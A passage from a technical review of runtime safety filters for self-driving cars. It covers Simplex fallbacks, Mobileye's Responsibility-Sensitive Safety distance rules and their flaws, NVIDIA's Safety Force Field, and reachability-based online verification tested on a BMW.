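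The car can also continue slowly in its lane. This avoids leaving a stopped car in traffic and gives the planner time to recover, but the fallback must follow the lane and respond to other road users, which is much of what the planner does. A fallback with more options generally needs more information about the road and is harder to verify.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha (2026), measured one side of this trade-off. They started from a fallback that detects obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm and responds by braking to a stop. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an object that is tall enough for its distance. The fallback has no lane information, because lane detection relies on machine learning and safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs.

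The researchers tested the fallback in the CARLA driving simulator with a learned driving model that they had made blind to a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the model alone hit it in all 10 runs, and the fallback stopped the car in time in all 10. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, the fallback still stopped the car in most runs, and only 10% of the trips were completed. The researchers then gave the fallback the model's lane markings so that it would only ease off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane. This raised the completion rate to 70%, still with no collisions.

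Bansal and colleagues argue that using the lane markings does not reduce safety, because the original guarantee covered only cases where only obstacle detection failed. This is true of the guarantee, but the two designs would behave differently on a road if the model both missed an obstacle and misplaced the lane. The original fallback would still brake, while the new one might place the obstacle in the next lane and only slow down. The experiments did not test this case because they assumed correct lane detection. They also included no moving obstacles.

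### When the planner gets control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the danger condition no longer holds. If the planner repeats its mistake, control can flip back and forth, which wears out the machinery and gives passengers a rough ride. A "latched" system keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the jet is on a course that clears the ground. Eberhart and colleagues return control only when the safety condition holds with some margin.

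Waiting before handing control back can slow the vehicle. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a small ground robot stayed within 0.9 metres of its path, as required for safety, but once the fallback took over, the fallback had to remain in control for 12.45 seconds, which lowered the robot's average speed. A shorter wait is possible, but it requires stricter checks when control is handed back. The reasons for waiting are stronger after a collision, which is why Koopman wanted Cruise's car to stay put until remote staff had given permission.

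A planner can sometimes correct itself before a handover is necessary. In a second experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer sent the planner information about the obstacle it had missed and requested a new trajectory. The fallback took over only if the new trajectory also failed the check. With a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 trips past an obstacle in its own lane, but success depended on the planner starting its lane change early enough. Retrying adds risk unless the check is always right, because each new proposal gives an imperfect checker another chance to approve an unsafe trajectory.

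*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes planners that reduce the need for a fallback. When a neighbouring car might cut in, the planner chooses a path that works for the next moment whether or not the car cuts in, and commits only once the other driver's intention is clear. A purely reactive system would continue normally until it detected the cut-in, then come to a cautious stop.

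### Tests on simulated roads and small vehicles

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies Simplex to lane changes in dense simulated traffic. Its system, Simplex-Drive, pairs a planner trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback that picks a velocity outside the "velocity obstacles", the set of velocities that would lead to a collision. A verified switch moves control between the two, and the paper also proves the whole design correct. In the simulations, the car always remained safe and drove as well as before, even when the learned planner was heading into danger.

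The result supports the proof, but it covers only one manoeuvre in simulation. Basic velocity-obstacle methods also assume that other road users will keep their current velocity. The time-to-collision rule made the same assumption in the highway example, and it failed when the car in front braked.

In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues tested a fallback controller in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle, among pedestrians and other vehicles. Their main planner gives each possible path a single score that combines progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles, so a path can score well by making fast progress while passing too close to an obstacle. A little sensor noise can then cause a collision. The fallback takes over in a "critical state", where only a restricted set of actions still guarantees that the vehicle can avoid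 collisions later. It allows for uncertainty in how the vehicle and the obstacles move.

The fallback significantly reduced collisions in deliberately difficult simulations. This was a good test because the fallback was correcting a realistic weakness in the planner instead of a fault the researchers had inserted. But results from a small test vehicle are a limited guide to how the fallback would perform in a two-tonne car on a public road.

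All these systems check whether the car will crash, but a safe command can still cause the trip to fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* studied this problem by inserting faults into a planner's high-level commands in a highway simulator. The faulty planner might skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much of its fuel budget to reach its destination. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make the car unsafe or the trip impossible. The fallback then follows the lane at reduced speed.

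Each method drove 108 simulated trips:

| Method | Trips completed | Trip-ending faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty planner alone | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Adapted version of Simplex-Drive | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission-level monitor | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex filter did not change the completion rate because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. In a smaller test with a learned planner, completion rose from 28% to 75% over 36 trips. The car completed 52% of trips with a one-step prediction and 72% with a four-step prediction, but eight steps added almost nothing. On trips without inserted faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

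In all 30 trips that the mission-level monitor failed to save, the fallback had taken over but proved insufficient. Dense traffic was involved in 21 of these trips. In 24, the car also failed on basic driving safety, which the framework defines by distance to other vehicles, time to collision and distance from the edge of the road. The monitor predicts where the planner's command will lead, but it doesn't check whether the fallback could keep the car safe from there. The Simplex guarantee depends on that condition. Without checking it, the monitor can hand over control when slowing down in the lane is no longer enough.

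## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the distance rule, its proof and its assumptions

A Simplex monitor must determine which states are recoverable, and in traffic that depends on what other drivers might do. If they might do anything, almost no moving car is in a recoverable state. RSS avoids this problem by limiting which actions by other drivers a car must account for. Given those limits, a filter can calculate from current positions and speeds whether braking will still prevent a crash.

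### A car that never causes a crash

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing, and the only sure way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. Mobileye's researchers therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. This goal is weaker than never being in a crash, and the two coincide only if all road users follow the rules. The paper proves that no collisions occur in that case.

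The researchers took their standard from the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted a mathematical version of it, partly because they thought that counting miles could never establish safety. It consists of five rules, in plain words:

1. Stay far enough back that you won't hit the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
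3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

RSS turns these into formulas. A situation is dangerous once two road users are closer than their safe distance, and a car that then fails to make the proper response is responsible for any crash that follows.

### The minimum following distance

Take two cars in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS covers, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The follower happens to be accelerating, takes a moment to react, and then brakes less hard than the leader. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

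$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- $\rho$ is the follower's response time,
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the follower might accelerate during that time,
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking the follower is sure to apply afterwards,
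- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking the follower has to expect from the leader.

The first three terms are the stopping distance from the wall example, with $\rho$ in place of the delay $\tau$. They add the distance the follower covers while reacting to the distance it covers while braking. The last term subtracts the leader's stopping distance because the leader, unlike a wall, moves forward while it stops.

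Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph) and the follower might accelerate at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds. It would then cover 15.4 metres and reach 31.5 m/s before braking. If it is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs up to another 124 metres to stop. A leader braking at 8 m/s² stops in 56 metres, so the minimum gap is about 83 metres. Raising the follower's guaranteed braking to 8 m/s² halves its braking distance to 62 metres and reduces the minimum gap to about 21 metres.

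| Response time | Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at | Minimum distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | no limit | 77 m |

The parameters therefore determine how the car drives, even though the formula and its proof stay the same. Learner drivers are often taught to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 metres at this speed. One setting leaves a gap of 2.8 seconds, which other drivers will keep moving into, while another leaves 0.7 seconds, which most people would call tailgating.

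In the earlier highway example, where the 2-second time-to-collision rule triggered too late, the cars were 20 metres apart. That is less than the shortest distance in the table, so an RSS filter would have been increasing the gap before the lead car braked.

### The proper response and the proof

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the follower may do anything during the response time except accelerate at more than $a_{\text{accel}}$. After that, it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still too short, it must remain stopped. The leader must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

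The proof takes the dangerous episodes one at a time. Suppose the follower starts at a safe distance. The gap can't shrink to zero without first passing through $d_{\min}$, so the situation always becomes dangerous before a collision. At that moment the gap is, by definition, just enough for the worst case. If the follower makes the proper response and the leader stays within its braking limit, either the gap becomes safe again or the follower stops without touching the leader. A stopped follower sets off again only when the distance is safe, so the same argument applies to the next episode.

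*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. The condition may use only current quantities, such as speeds and gaps, so that a computer can check it immediately. If the condition holds, the response will keep the car safe from then on. The safe distance therefore serves the same purpose as the recoverable set $R$ in Simplex, and checking it takes only a few multiplications.

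A real road has more than two cars, and responses to different cars could conflict, as the override rules for the red light and the ambulance did. RSS avoids this by checking our car against each of the others separately. On a single lane, every check produces an upper limit on acceleration, such as "at most 3 m/s²" or "at most −4 m/s²". The car satisfies all the limits by obeying the lowest one. With ten other cars nearby, RSS makes ten checks and never has to consider combinations of cars.

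This works only because Mobileye's researchers chose duties that don't conflict. They point out that if RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another came up fast from behind, a car between a braking leader and a speeding follower would have to accelerate and brake at once. So RSS leaves that duty out, and the front car's only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than the limit. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no good reason and a motorcyclist runs into it, as happened with Zoox, RSS would normally hold the motorcyclist responsible. An RSS filter offers little protection against that kind of false intervention.

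### Cutting in, junctions and hidden pedestrians

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The safe sideways distance must leave a small margin between the cars even if both drift towards each other during the response time and then steer to stop the drift. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. Cars travelling side by side are already too close along the road, so if they drift towards each other, they must stop drifting. If one car is catching up with another in its lane, it must brake.

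Two cars whose routes cross at a junction are safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route. If it can't, they can still be safe if the car with priority has room to stop behind it. If neither car can stop in time, the times at which they could reach the crossing point must not overlap. A green light therefore gives a car priority but doesn't allow it to drive into someone stuck in the junction.

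This can lead RSS to assign blame oddly. If a driver enters against the right of way, and the car with priority has room to stop but fails to brake, RSS can hold that car solely responsible. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concedes that people would often also blame the driver who entered. It argues that the model errs in a useful direction, because it never clears Mobileye's own car where human judgement would blame it. This argument works well for a filter but is less convincing for settling liability after a crash, which Mobileye also wants RSS to do.

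Hidden road users are harder to handle. Mobileye considers a child who might run out from between parked cars at 10 km/h. The car's camera may not see the child until the car is 0.3 metres from the child's path. To be sure of stopping in time, the car would have to drive below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, along every row of parked cars. Nobody would accept that, so RSS lets the car assume that some things won't happen.

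Mobileye's documents differ on what the car may assume about hidden pedestrians. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, it may assume that one will not suddenly run into its path. Under the pre-crash paper's stricter test, a car that hits a previously hidden child escapes responsibility only if it was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the child was visible, kept braking until impact, and averaged less than the child's speed between first sight and impact. A car passing parked vehicles at 30 km/h could meet the first standard and easily fail the second.

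A similar problem arises when our car follows another at a safe distance and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. RSS allowed our car to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. At 30 m/s, our car might be 21 metres behind the leader but need 77 metres to stop. It must swerve if it can do so without hitting anyone else. If a car alongside prevents this, our car hits the stationary one at speed, even though it has obeyed RSS completely. Mobileye's researchers acknowledge that such a crash may have no clear culprit.

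### RSS as a filter

*An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a presentation by Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye, describes RSS as the checker in a "doer-checker" pair, which substitutes the proper response when the planner's action is unsafe. Weast also announced ad-rss-lib, an open-source C++ library that does the checking. At the time, the library covered only the rules for cars following or meeting each other, cars side by side on multilane roads, and intersections.

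Before the library runs, the developer's software turns sensor data into an RSS "world model", which includes the road users around the car. The library then extracts the situations to check, checks each for danger, resolves the separate responses into one, and converts the result into restrictions on the car. The developer's software must then enforce these restrictions on the commands sent to the brakes and steering.

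Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s, with a lorry 60 metres ahead at the same speed and a van alongside in the next lane. The filter uses the cautious setting of 4 m/s². The van is too close lengthways but far enough away sideways, so that pair is not dangerous. The car and the lorry are a dangerous pair because they are in the same lane and closer than the minimum distance of 83 metres. If the planner proposes to hold the car's speed, the filter has to make the car brake at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over. Slowing by 1 m/s cuts the minimum distance by about 8 metres, so the car would be safe again at about 27 m/s, after three-quarters of a second of braking.

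Even so, passengers would feel the braking, and many would see no reason for it. The required braking is the same whether the gap is one metre too short or fifty, so a planner that drives close to the limit will trigger frequent small jolts. The planner must be trained or programmed to keep the gap some margin above $d_{\min}$, so that the filter acts only in emergencies.

The distance formula also assumes that the positions and speeds in the world model are right. Mobileye's researchers have a separate model for sensing errors.

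### Brakes, slopes and ice

A driver can't see how hard the car in front can brake. From published stopping distances, Weast calculated average braking of 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 and 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic. With these values in the formula, and the same response time and acceleration as before, a Civic following a Porsche at 30 m/s needs a gap of 40 metres.

For a Porsche following a Civic, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the Porsche needs about 5 metres. The formula gives zero because the Porsche has better brakes and would stop no farther forward than the Civic, even if it started at the Civic's bumper. But it would hit the Civic before they stopped. During the half-second response time, the Porsche gains 1.4 metres on the braking Civic, and it gains another 3.6 metres before its stronger brakes bring the two cars to the same speed.

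Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this error while modelling RSS on a computer, and proposed an extra formula for such cases. The original proof takes it for granted that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's maximum. When that is true, the cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped, and the formula is correct. The mistake is easy to fix, but it had survived in a short proof that its authors had published for anyone to check. (Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the research that found it.)

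A better formula would not solve the other problems that Koopman and colleagues raise. Tyres have limited grip, so a car going round a bend has less of it left for braking, and gravity works against the brakes downhill. Overheated brakes, worn tyres or a puddle can weaken the following car's braking without warning.

Differences in braking between the two cars are more dangerous than conditions that affect both equally. On a 10% downhill slope, each car loses about 1 m/s² of braking. For two cars that could otherwise brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance grows by less than a metre if both are on the slope, but from 21 to 30 metres if only the follower is. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader that brakes with its wheels in the cleared tracks of a snowy road, while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. The leader can also stop faster than any brakes allow, for instance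 by hitting a boulder that has fallen onto the road. It has then exceeded the braking limit that the proof assumes, so the proof no longer applies and the follower may crash.

Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum following distances at 25 m/s (56 mph) for many combinations of braking ability. If the follower can brake at 0.6 to 1 g and the leader at 0.7 to 1 g, the follower needs 40.5 metres. A follower on ice behind the same leader needs 695 metres. The distances ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres across all combinations. No single distance suits all conditions, because one long enough to be safe on ice would make the car useless on a dry summer road.

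Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat, dry pavement" or "hill with possible ice", and proving RSS safe within each using that region's worst values. The car picks the region from the weather, its map and its sensor observations. Near freezing, for example, it would switch to a region with cautious values before a bridge, where ice forms first. This makes the distances practical and keeps the proofs intact, but the car's safety now depends on choosing the right region, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard the clean separation between the proofs and the choice of region as the method's advantage.

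Mobileye's researchers accept that a follower can never know the leader's exact braking ability, and that assuming a very high $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ would cover nearly every case but slow traffic severely. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between humans and robots and between dry roads and snow, so that everyone knows what they may assume about others. A Porsche could still brake harder than the legal limit, but the limit would change who is responsible if it did.

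### Which assumptions developers must declare

The closest thing to such regulation is IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard from the engineering body IEEE. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers have to consider in their safety models. For the RSS distance rule, this means developers have to make an assumption about how hard the car in front might brake. The standard applies to any safety model, so a company can comply without using RSS.

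The IEEE working group behind the standard acknowledges that it leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and that complying with it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe in all scenarios. A follow-up guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to decide which scenarios and road users are relevant at a given moment and to find and validate ranges of values for the assumptions. The group has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025.

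This falls some way short of what Mobileye asked for. Two companies can declare different assumptions about how hard the car in front might brake, say 6 and 10 m/s², and their cars will follow at very different distances. But the standard does make the assumption visible, so a regulator or a court can ask why a company chose it. China has gone further towards adopting RSS. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance there approved a standard in 2019 that takes its definitions of minimum distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS.

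### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a rival model in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts with a "safety procedure", which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while straightening out. It then assigns each road user a region of space and time containing every place it could be at each future moment if it carried out this procedure, braking anywhere between the required minimum and the physical maximum. A car's region grows with its speed.

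The model's main rule is that two road users must each carry out their safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before their claims overlap and for as long as they do. Two cars driving towards each other must act by the time their combined stopping distances equal the gap between them. When one car follows another, only the follower has to act, because braking by the leader would not help.

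The proof is by contradiction. The model defines the procedures so that a claim never grows while its owner carries out the procedure. Suppose two claims overlapped even though both road users had obeyed the rule. Both must have started braking while the claims were still apart, and neither claim has grown since. So the claims can't overlap, which means there is no collision.

NVIDIA's main criticism of RSS concerns dense traffic. Nistér and colleagues point out that a driver changing lanes in a jam often has to move in diagonally, without a safe distance from the car behind either lengthways or sideways. RSS can't permit this because it measures the two distances separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. The criticism is fair. Even if both cars are moving at 1 m/s and the follower is sure to brake at 4 m/s² after half a second, RSS requires about 1.6 metres between them, and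 a driver in a real jam may wait a long time for that gap. Safety Force Field compares whole shapes, so it can let the car edge forward. It also works where there are no lanes, such as in a car park, although RSS has separate definitions for that.

NVIDIA's rival model leaves reaction time out of its core. Each road user must allow for its own delays, and NVIDIA says that its in-car version adds margins for reaction time and for imperfections in the rest of the software. The same numbers are therefore still needed, but they are less visible. As a filter, the model works much like ad-rss-lib. *Safety Force Field*, NVIDIA's software documentation, describes a module that takes in the obstacles and the car's own motion, predicts which collisions would remain after all road users had carried out their safety procedures, and turns these predictions into limits on the controls.

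Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), published that same month, said that NVIDIA's model failed to match RSS. The version on Intel's site calls the model "an inferior version of RSS dressed in green and black" and complains that NVIDIA had earlier backed out of a proposed partnership. Both models assume a minimum and a maximum for braking, start from the worst case, and guarantee no collisions if everyone complies, but they treat sideways movement differently. Because they rest on the same kind of assumptions, neither guarantee holds when ice reduces braking below the assumed minimum or when unexpectedly good brakes exceed the assumed maximum.

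### RSS against crash types and recorded traffic

Mobileye tested RSS on paper, using NHTSA's list of 37 situations that lead to crashes. Together, these account for about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in 2004 data. Mobileye set aside the situations with only one vehicle, such as loss of control, and worked out who would be responsible under RSS in each of the rest. In a rear-end crash, for example, the following car is responsible because it failed to brake as required. When a car drifts into oncoming traffic, the drifting car is normally responsible.

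Mobileye concluded that the model matches human judgement. The exercise shows that the definitions yield a verdict in a wide range of situations, which a list of override rules would not. But Mobileye both wrote the model and judged whether its verdicts were sensible, and it used no recordings or measurements. In the same document, Mobileye predicts that cars following RSS would be responsible for crashes at a rate 1,000 times lower than human drivers, but the 37 scenarios provide no evidence for or against that figure.

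Later researchers have been less satisfied with how RSS assigns responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS would count a departure from the proper response against a vehicle even when the departure helps other road users. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous encounters in which another vehicle challenges the car under test. To check who was responsible, it replays each encounter with a reference driver in place of the tested car. RSS is one of three reference drivers, but it serves only as a secondary check. The main reference driver brakes gradually as the danger grows, which resembles real drivers more closely than a switch between safe and unsafe.

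Researchers can also test the rules on recorded traffic by counting how often human drivers break them. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) translated two of the rules, on following distance and sideways distance, into a formal language that a computer can check against data. They checked the translated rules against 29 recordings of highway traffic from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. Each recording had 48 cars on average and followed each car for about seven seconds. The team assumed a response time of 0.5 seconds, a follower that might accelerate at up to 5.5 m/s² and would brake at no less than 4 m/s², and a leader that might brake at up to 10 m/s².

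In 5.7% of the monitored cases, a situation became dangerous and the cars did not respond properly. In another 5.6%, the cars were already in a dangerous situation when the recording began and then broke the rules. Hekmatnejad and colleagues concluded that violations are infrequent, assuming fast reactions. Each check took 21 milliseconds on average on an ordinary computer, so computing time is no obstacle.

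In one recorded RSS violation, a car changed lanes and ended up about 20 metres ahead of another, at roughly 10 m/s. The gap fell below the minimum, recovered, and fell below it again a moment later. Under RSS, the rear driver then had half a second to react before having to brake at 4 m/s². The driver never braked that hard and so failed to respond properly by the RSS standard. The recording continues for nearly two more seconds with no crash. The driver seems to have judged, correctly, that the car in front was not about to make an emergency stop.

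The team took one busy recording and counted violations under different assumptions. The lenient version assumes the follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more and the leader at no more than 5 m/s². The strict version assumes the follower brakes at only 2 m/s² or more and the leader at up to 15 m/s². The limits on acceleration and sideways movement also differed between the versions.

| Assumptions | Response time 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
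|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| Standard | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| Strict | 261 | 583 | 902 |

The driving is identical in all nine cells, yet the number of violations varies by a factor of 45. Half a second is also an optimistically short response time for human drivers. Raising it to 2 seconds triples the number of violations under the standard settings. The finding that violations are infrequent therefore depends as much on the chosen parameters as on the drivers.

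The sideways settings also had a large effect. With the standard values, two cars driving exactly parallel need 1.9 metres between them. But 1.8-metre-wide cars centred in 3.5-metre lanes are only 1.7 metres apart, so cars driving normally in adjacent lanes would be too close. Many of the violations were of the limit on sideways acceleration, and some of these may be noise. The team calculated accelerations at intervals of a tenth of a second. If accelerations are calculated from positions at that interval, an error of one centimetre in a single position can shift the result by 2 m/s².

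Response time also matters when part of the driving software runs on a computer outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) addresses this situation. In the example at 30 m/s where both cars brake at 8 m/s², a network delay of a tenth of a second adds more than 4 metres to the 21-metre minimum distance.

Parameters this important should ideally come from data. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) estimates them from recordings of everyday driving in Los Angeles. Because crashes and near-crashes are rare in such data, the method searches for the parameter values that best fit safe and safety-critical driving together, and uses each to check the other. A car calibrated this way should keep distances that seem normal to the drivers around it. Its safety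 proof, however, assumes that the car ahead will not brake harder than a set limit, and ordinary driving contains very few emergency stops from which to estimate that limit.

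## Checking where vehicles can go and correcting unsafe commands

RSS has a separate rule for each kind of encounter, such as following, drifting sideways or crossing. A filter can instead compute every place other road users could reach in the next few seconds and accept only plans that avoid all those places. Filters based on control barrier functions change the planner's command just enough to stop a safety margin from shrinking too fast.

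### Every place another car could reach

A reachable set contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a given time under stated limits. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s in a 50 km/h zone and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². It could be 7.5 to 12.4 metres further along after one second, 10 to 26 metres after two, and 10 to 68 metres after five, since by then it might have stopped or might be driving at the speed limit. If it can also turn or change lanes, the set spreads sideways.

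Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried the idea in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Their check allowed for sensor noise and disturbances. They considered the car safe if the space it might occupy never overlapped the space other road users might occupy.

As in RSS, the limits have to rule out some behaviour by other drivers. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that a car in dense traffic would probably have a collision every few seconds if every other driver were trying to hit it.

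In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. They tested their filter on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users.

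### From a proposal to a verified trajectory

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure in detail. Each planning cycle has five steps:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory that avoids the most likely movements of other road users.
2. A prediction tool computes the reachable set of each road user, covering all legal movements.
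3. The filter finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still stay safe indefinitely.
4. From that point, the filter plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the reachable sets and ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If this works, the car may follow the proposal up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If it doesn't, the car keeps following the trajectory that the filter verified in an earlier cycle.

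The car normally verifies a new trajectory before it reaches the fail-safe part of the old one, so it rarely has to make the emergency manoeuvre. The proof is the same as for the escape trajectories that a Simplex monitor keeps in reserve, and it starts from a standstill, which is safe.

Computing exactly where a car could stay safe forever would take too long, so the filter uses two conditions, either of which guarantees safety. The car must be far enough back either to brake if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop or to swerve into an adjacent lane. With the limits that Pek and Althoff used, a car at 12.5 m/s needs about 23 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle but only about 15 metres to swerve around it. Swerving can therefore start later, provided that the adjacent lane will be free however other road users legally move. The filter plans a swerve only when braking is not enough.

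The filter plans the forward motion first and then the sideways motion. Splitting them makes each a convex optimization problem, which a solver can finish quickly without getting stuck on a solution that is only locally best. However, the filter can miss some manoeuvres that combine hard braking and steering.

### Foam obstacles and commuter traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car in its lane. The filter took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car.

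In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane while the software simulated it stepping out at 1.5 m/s. The BMW moved into the next lane at about 12 m/s and then stopped. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds in the three experiments, on a processor that the team had slowed to about a third of its normal speed.

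These experiments show that a real car can follow the planned escapes. They are weaker evidence of how the car would perform in traffic, because the moving obstacles existed only in the car's software and the team timed the pedestrian's step to force a swerve.

For a test in traffic, the team drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times on a weekday afternoon in March 2019. A human drove, and the team later checked whether the filter would have accepted the driver's inputs. On the drive with the most rejections, it rejected 101 of 6,157, or 1.6%. Pek and Althoff went through each rejection by hand:

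| Reason for the rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---:|---|
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |

Pek and Althoff conclude that the filter is not overly conservative. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, which they think passengers would not immediately recognise as an intervention. But the percentage is low partly because the filter checks four or five times a second. The drives took 23 minutes on average. Even if every unjustified intervention had lasted as long as the longest one, the 54 unjustified rejections would make up about seven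 episodes, or one every three minutes. A robotaxi that slowed by up to 30% for no reason that often would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it. Pek and Althoff also generously count as justified 18 interventions in which the car was merely uncertain.

Most of the unjustified rejections occurred because the prediction did not yet include right-of-way rules, so it included the possibility that oncoming cars might turn across the BMW's path. Adding those rules would shrink the reachable sets and remove the false alarms, but the guarantee would no longer cover an oncoming driver who ignores them. The prediction tool can adjust to a road user's misbehaviour only after it starts.

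Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on common-sense rules that other drivers may not follow. Their own guarantee also depends on how others behave, although it relies on traffic law, which is a better-established standard than Mobileye's rules. It also depends on numbers that no law contains. In the BMW experiments, for example, the prediction assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which is slower than the 2.8 m/s of the running child in Mobileye's example.

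### Gentle braking needs a longer prediction

The filter has to predict other road users for as long as the fail-safe trajectory lasts. From 50 km/h, a car takes 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² but 7 seconds at a more comfortable 2 m/s². For the example car that started at 10 m/s, the reachable set is 37 metres long after 3.5 seconds and 86 metres long after 7. A filter that plans gentler emergency stops will therefore reject more proposals. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise for this reason.

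Computing time also varies with the number of road users, because each needs its own prediction. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse check that overestimates where others can go, then refine it for as long as time allows. If time runs out, the car still has a valid answer, though it may be too cautious.

Pek and Althoff's filter averaged 36 milliseconds for prediction and planning together in dense traffic, so *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) is too sweeping in calling real-time verification in complex environments still infeasible. But the filter relied on a map with lanes, and it produced false alarms when another vehicle left the mapped area.

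*SanDRA* (2025) uses set-based prediction and fail-safe plans to safeguard a large language model that makes driving decisions. Its safety guarantee covers any behaviour by other road users that fits the assumed traffic rules.

### Reachable sets on a one-tenth-scale car

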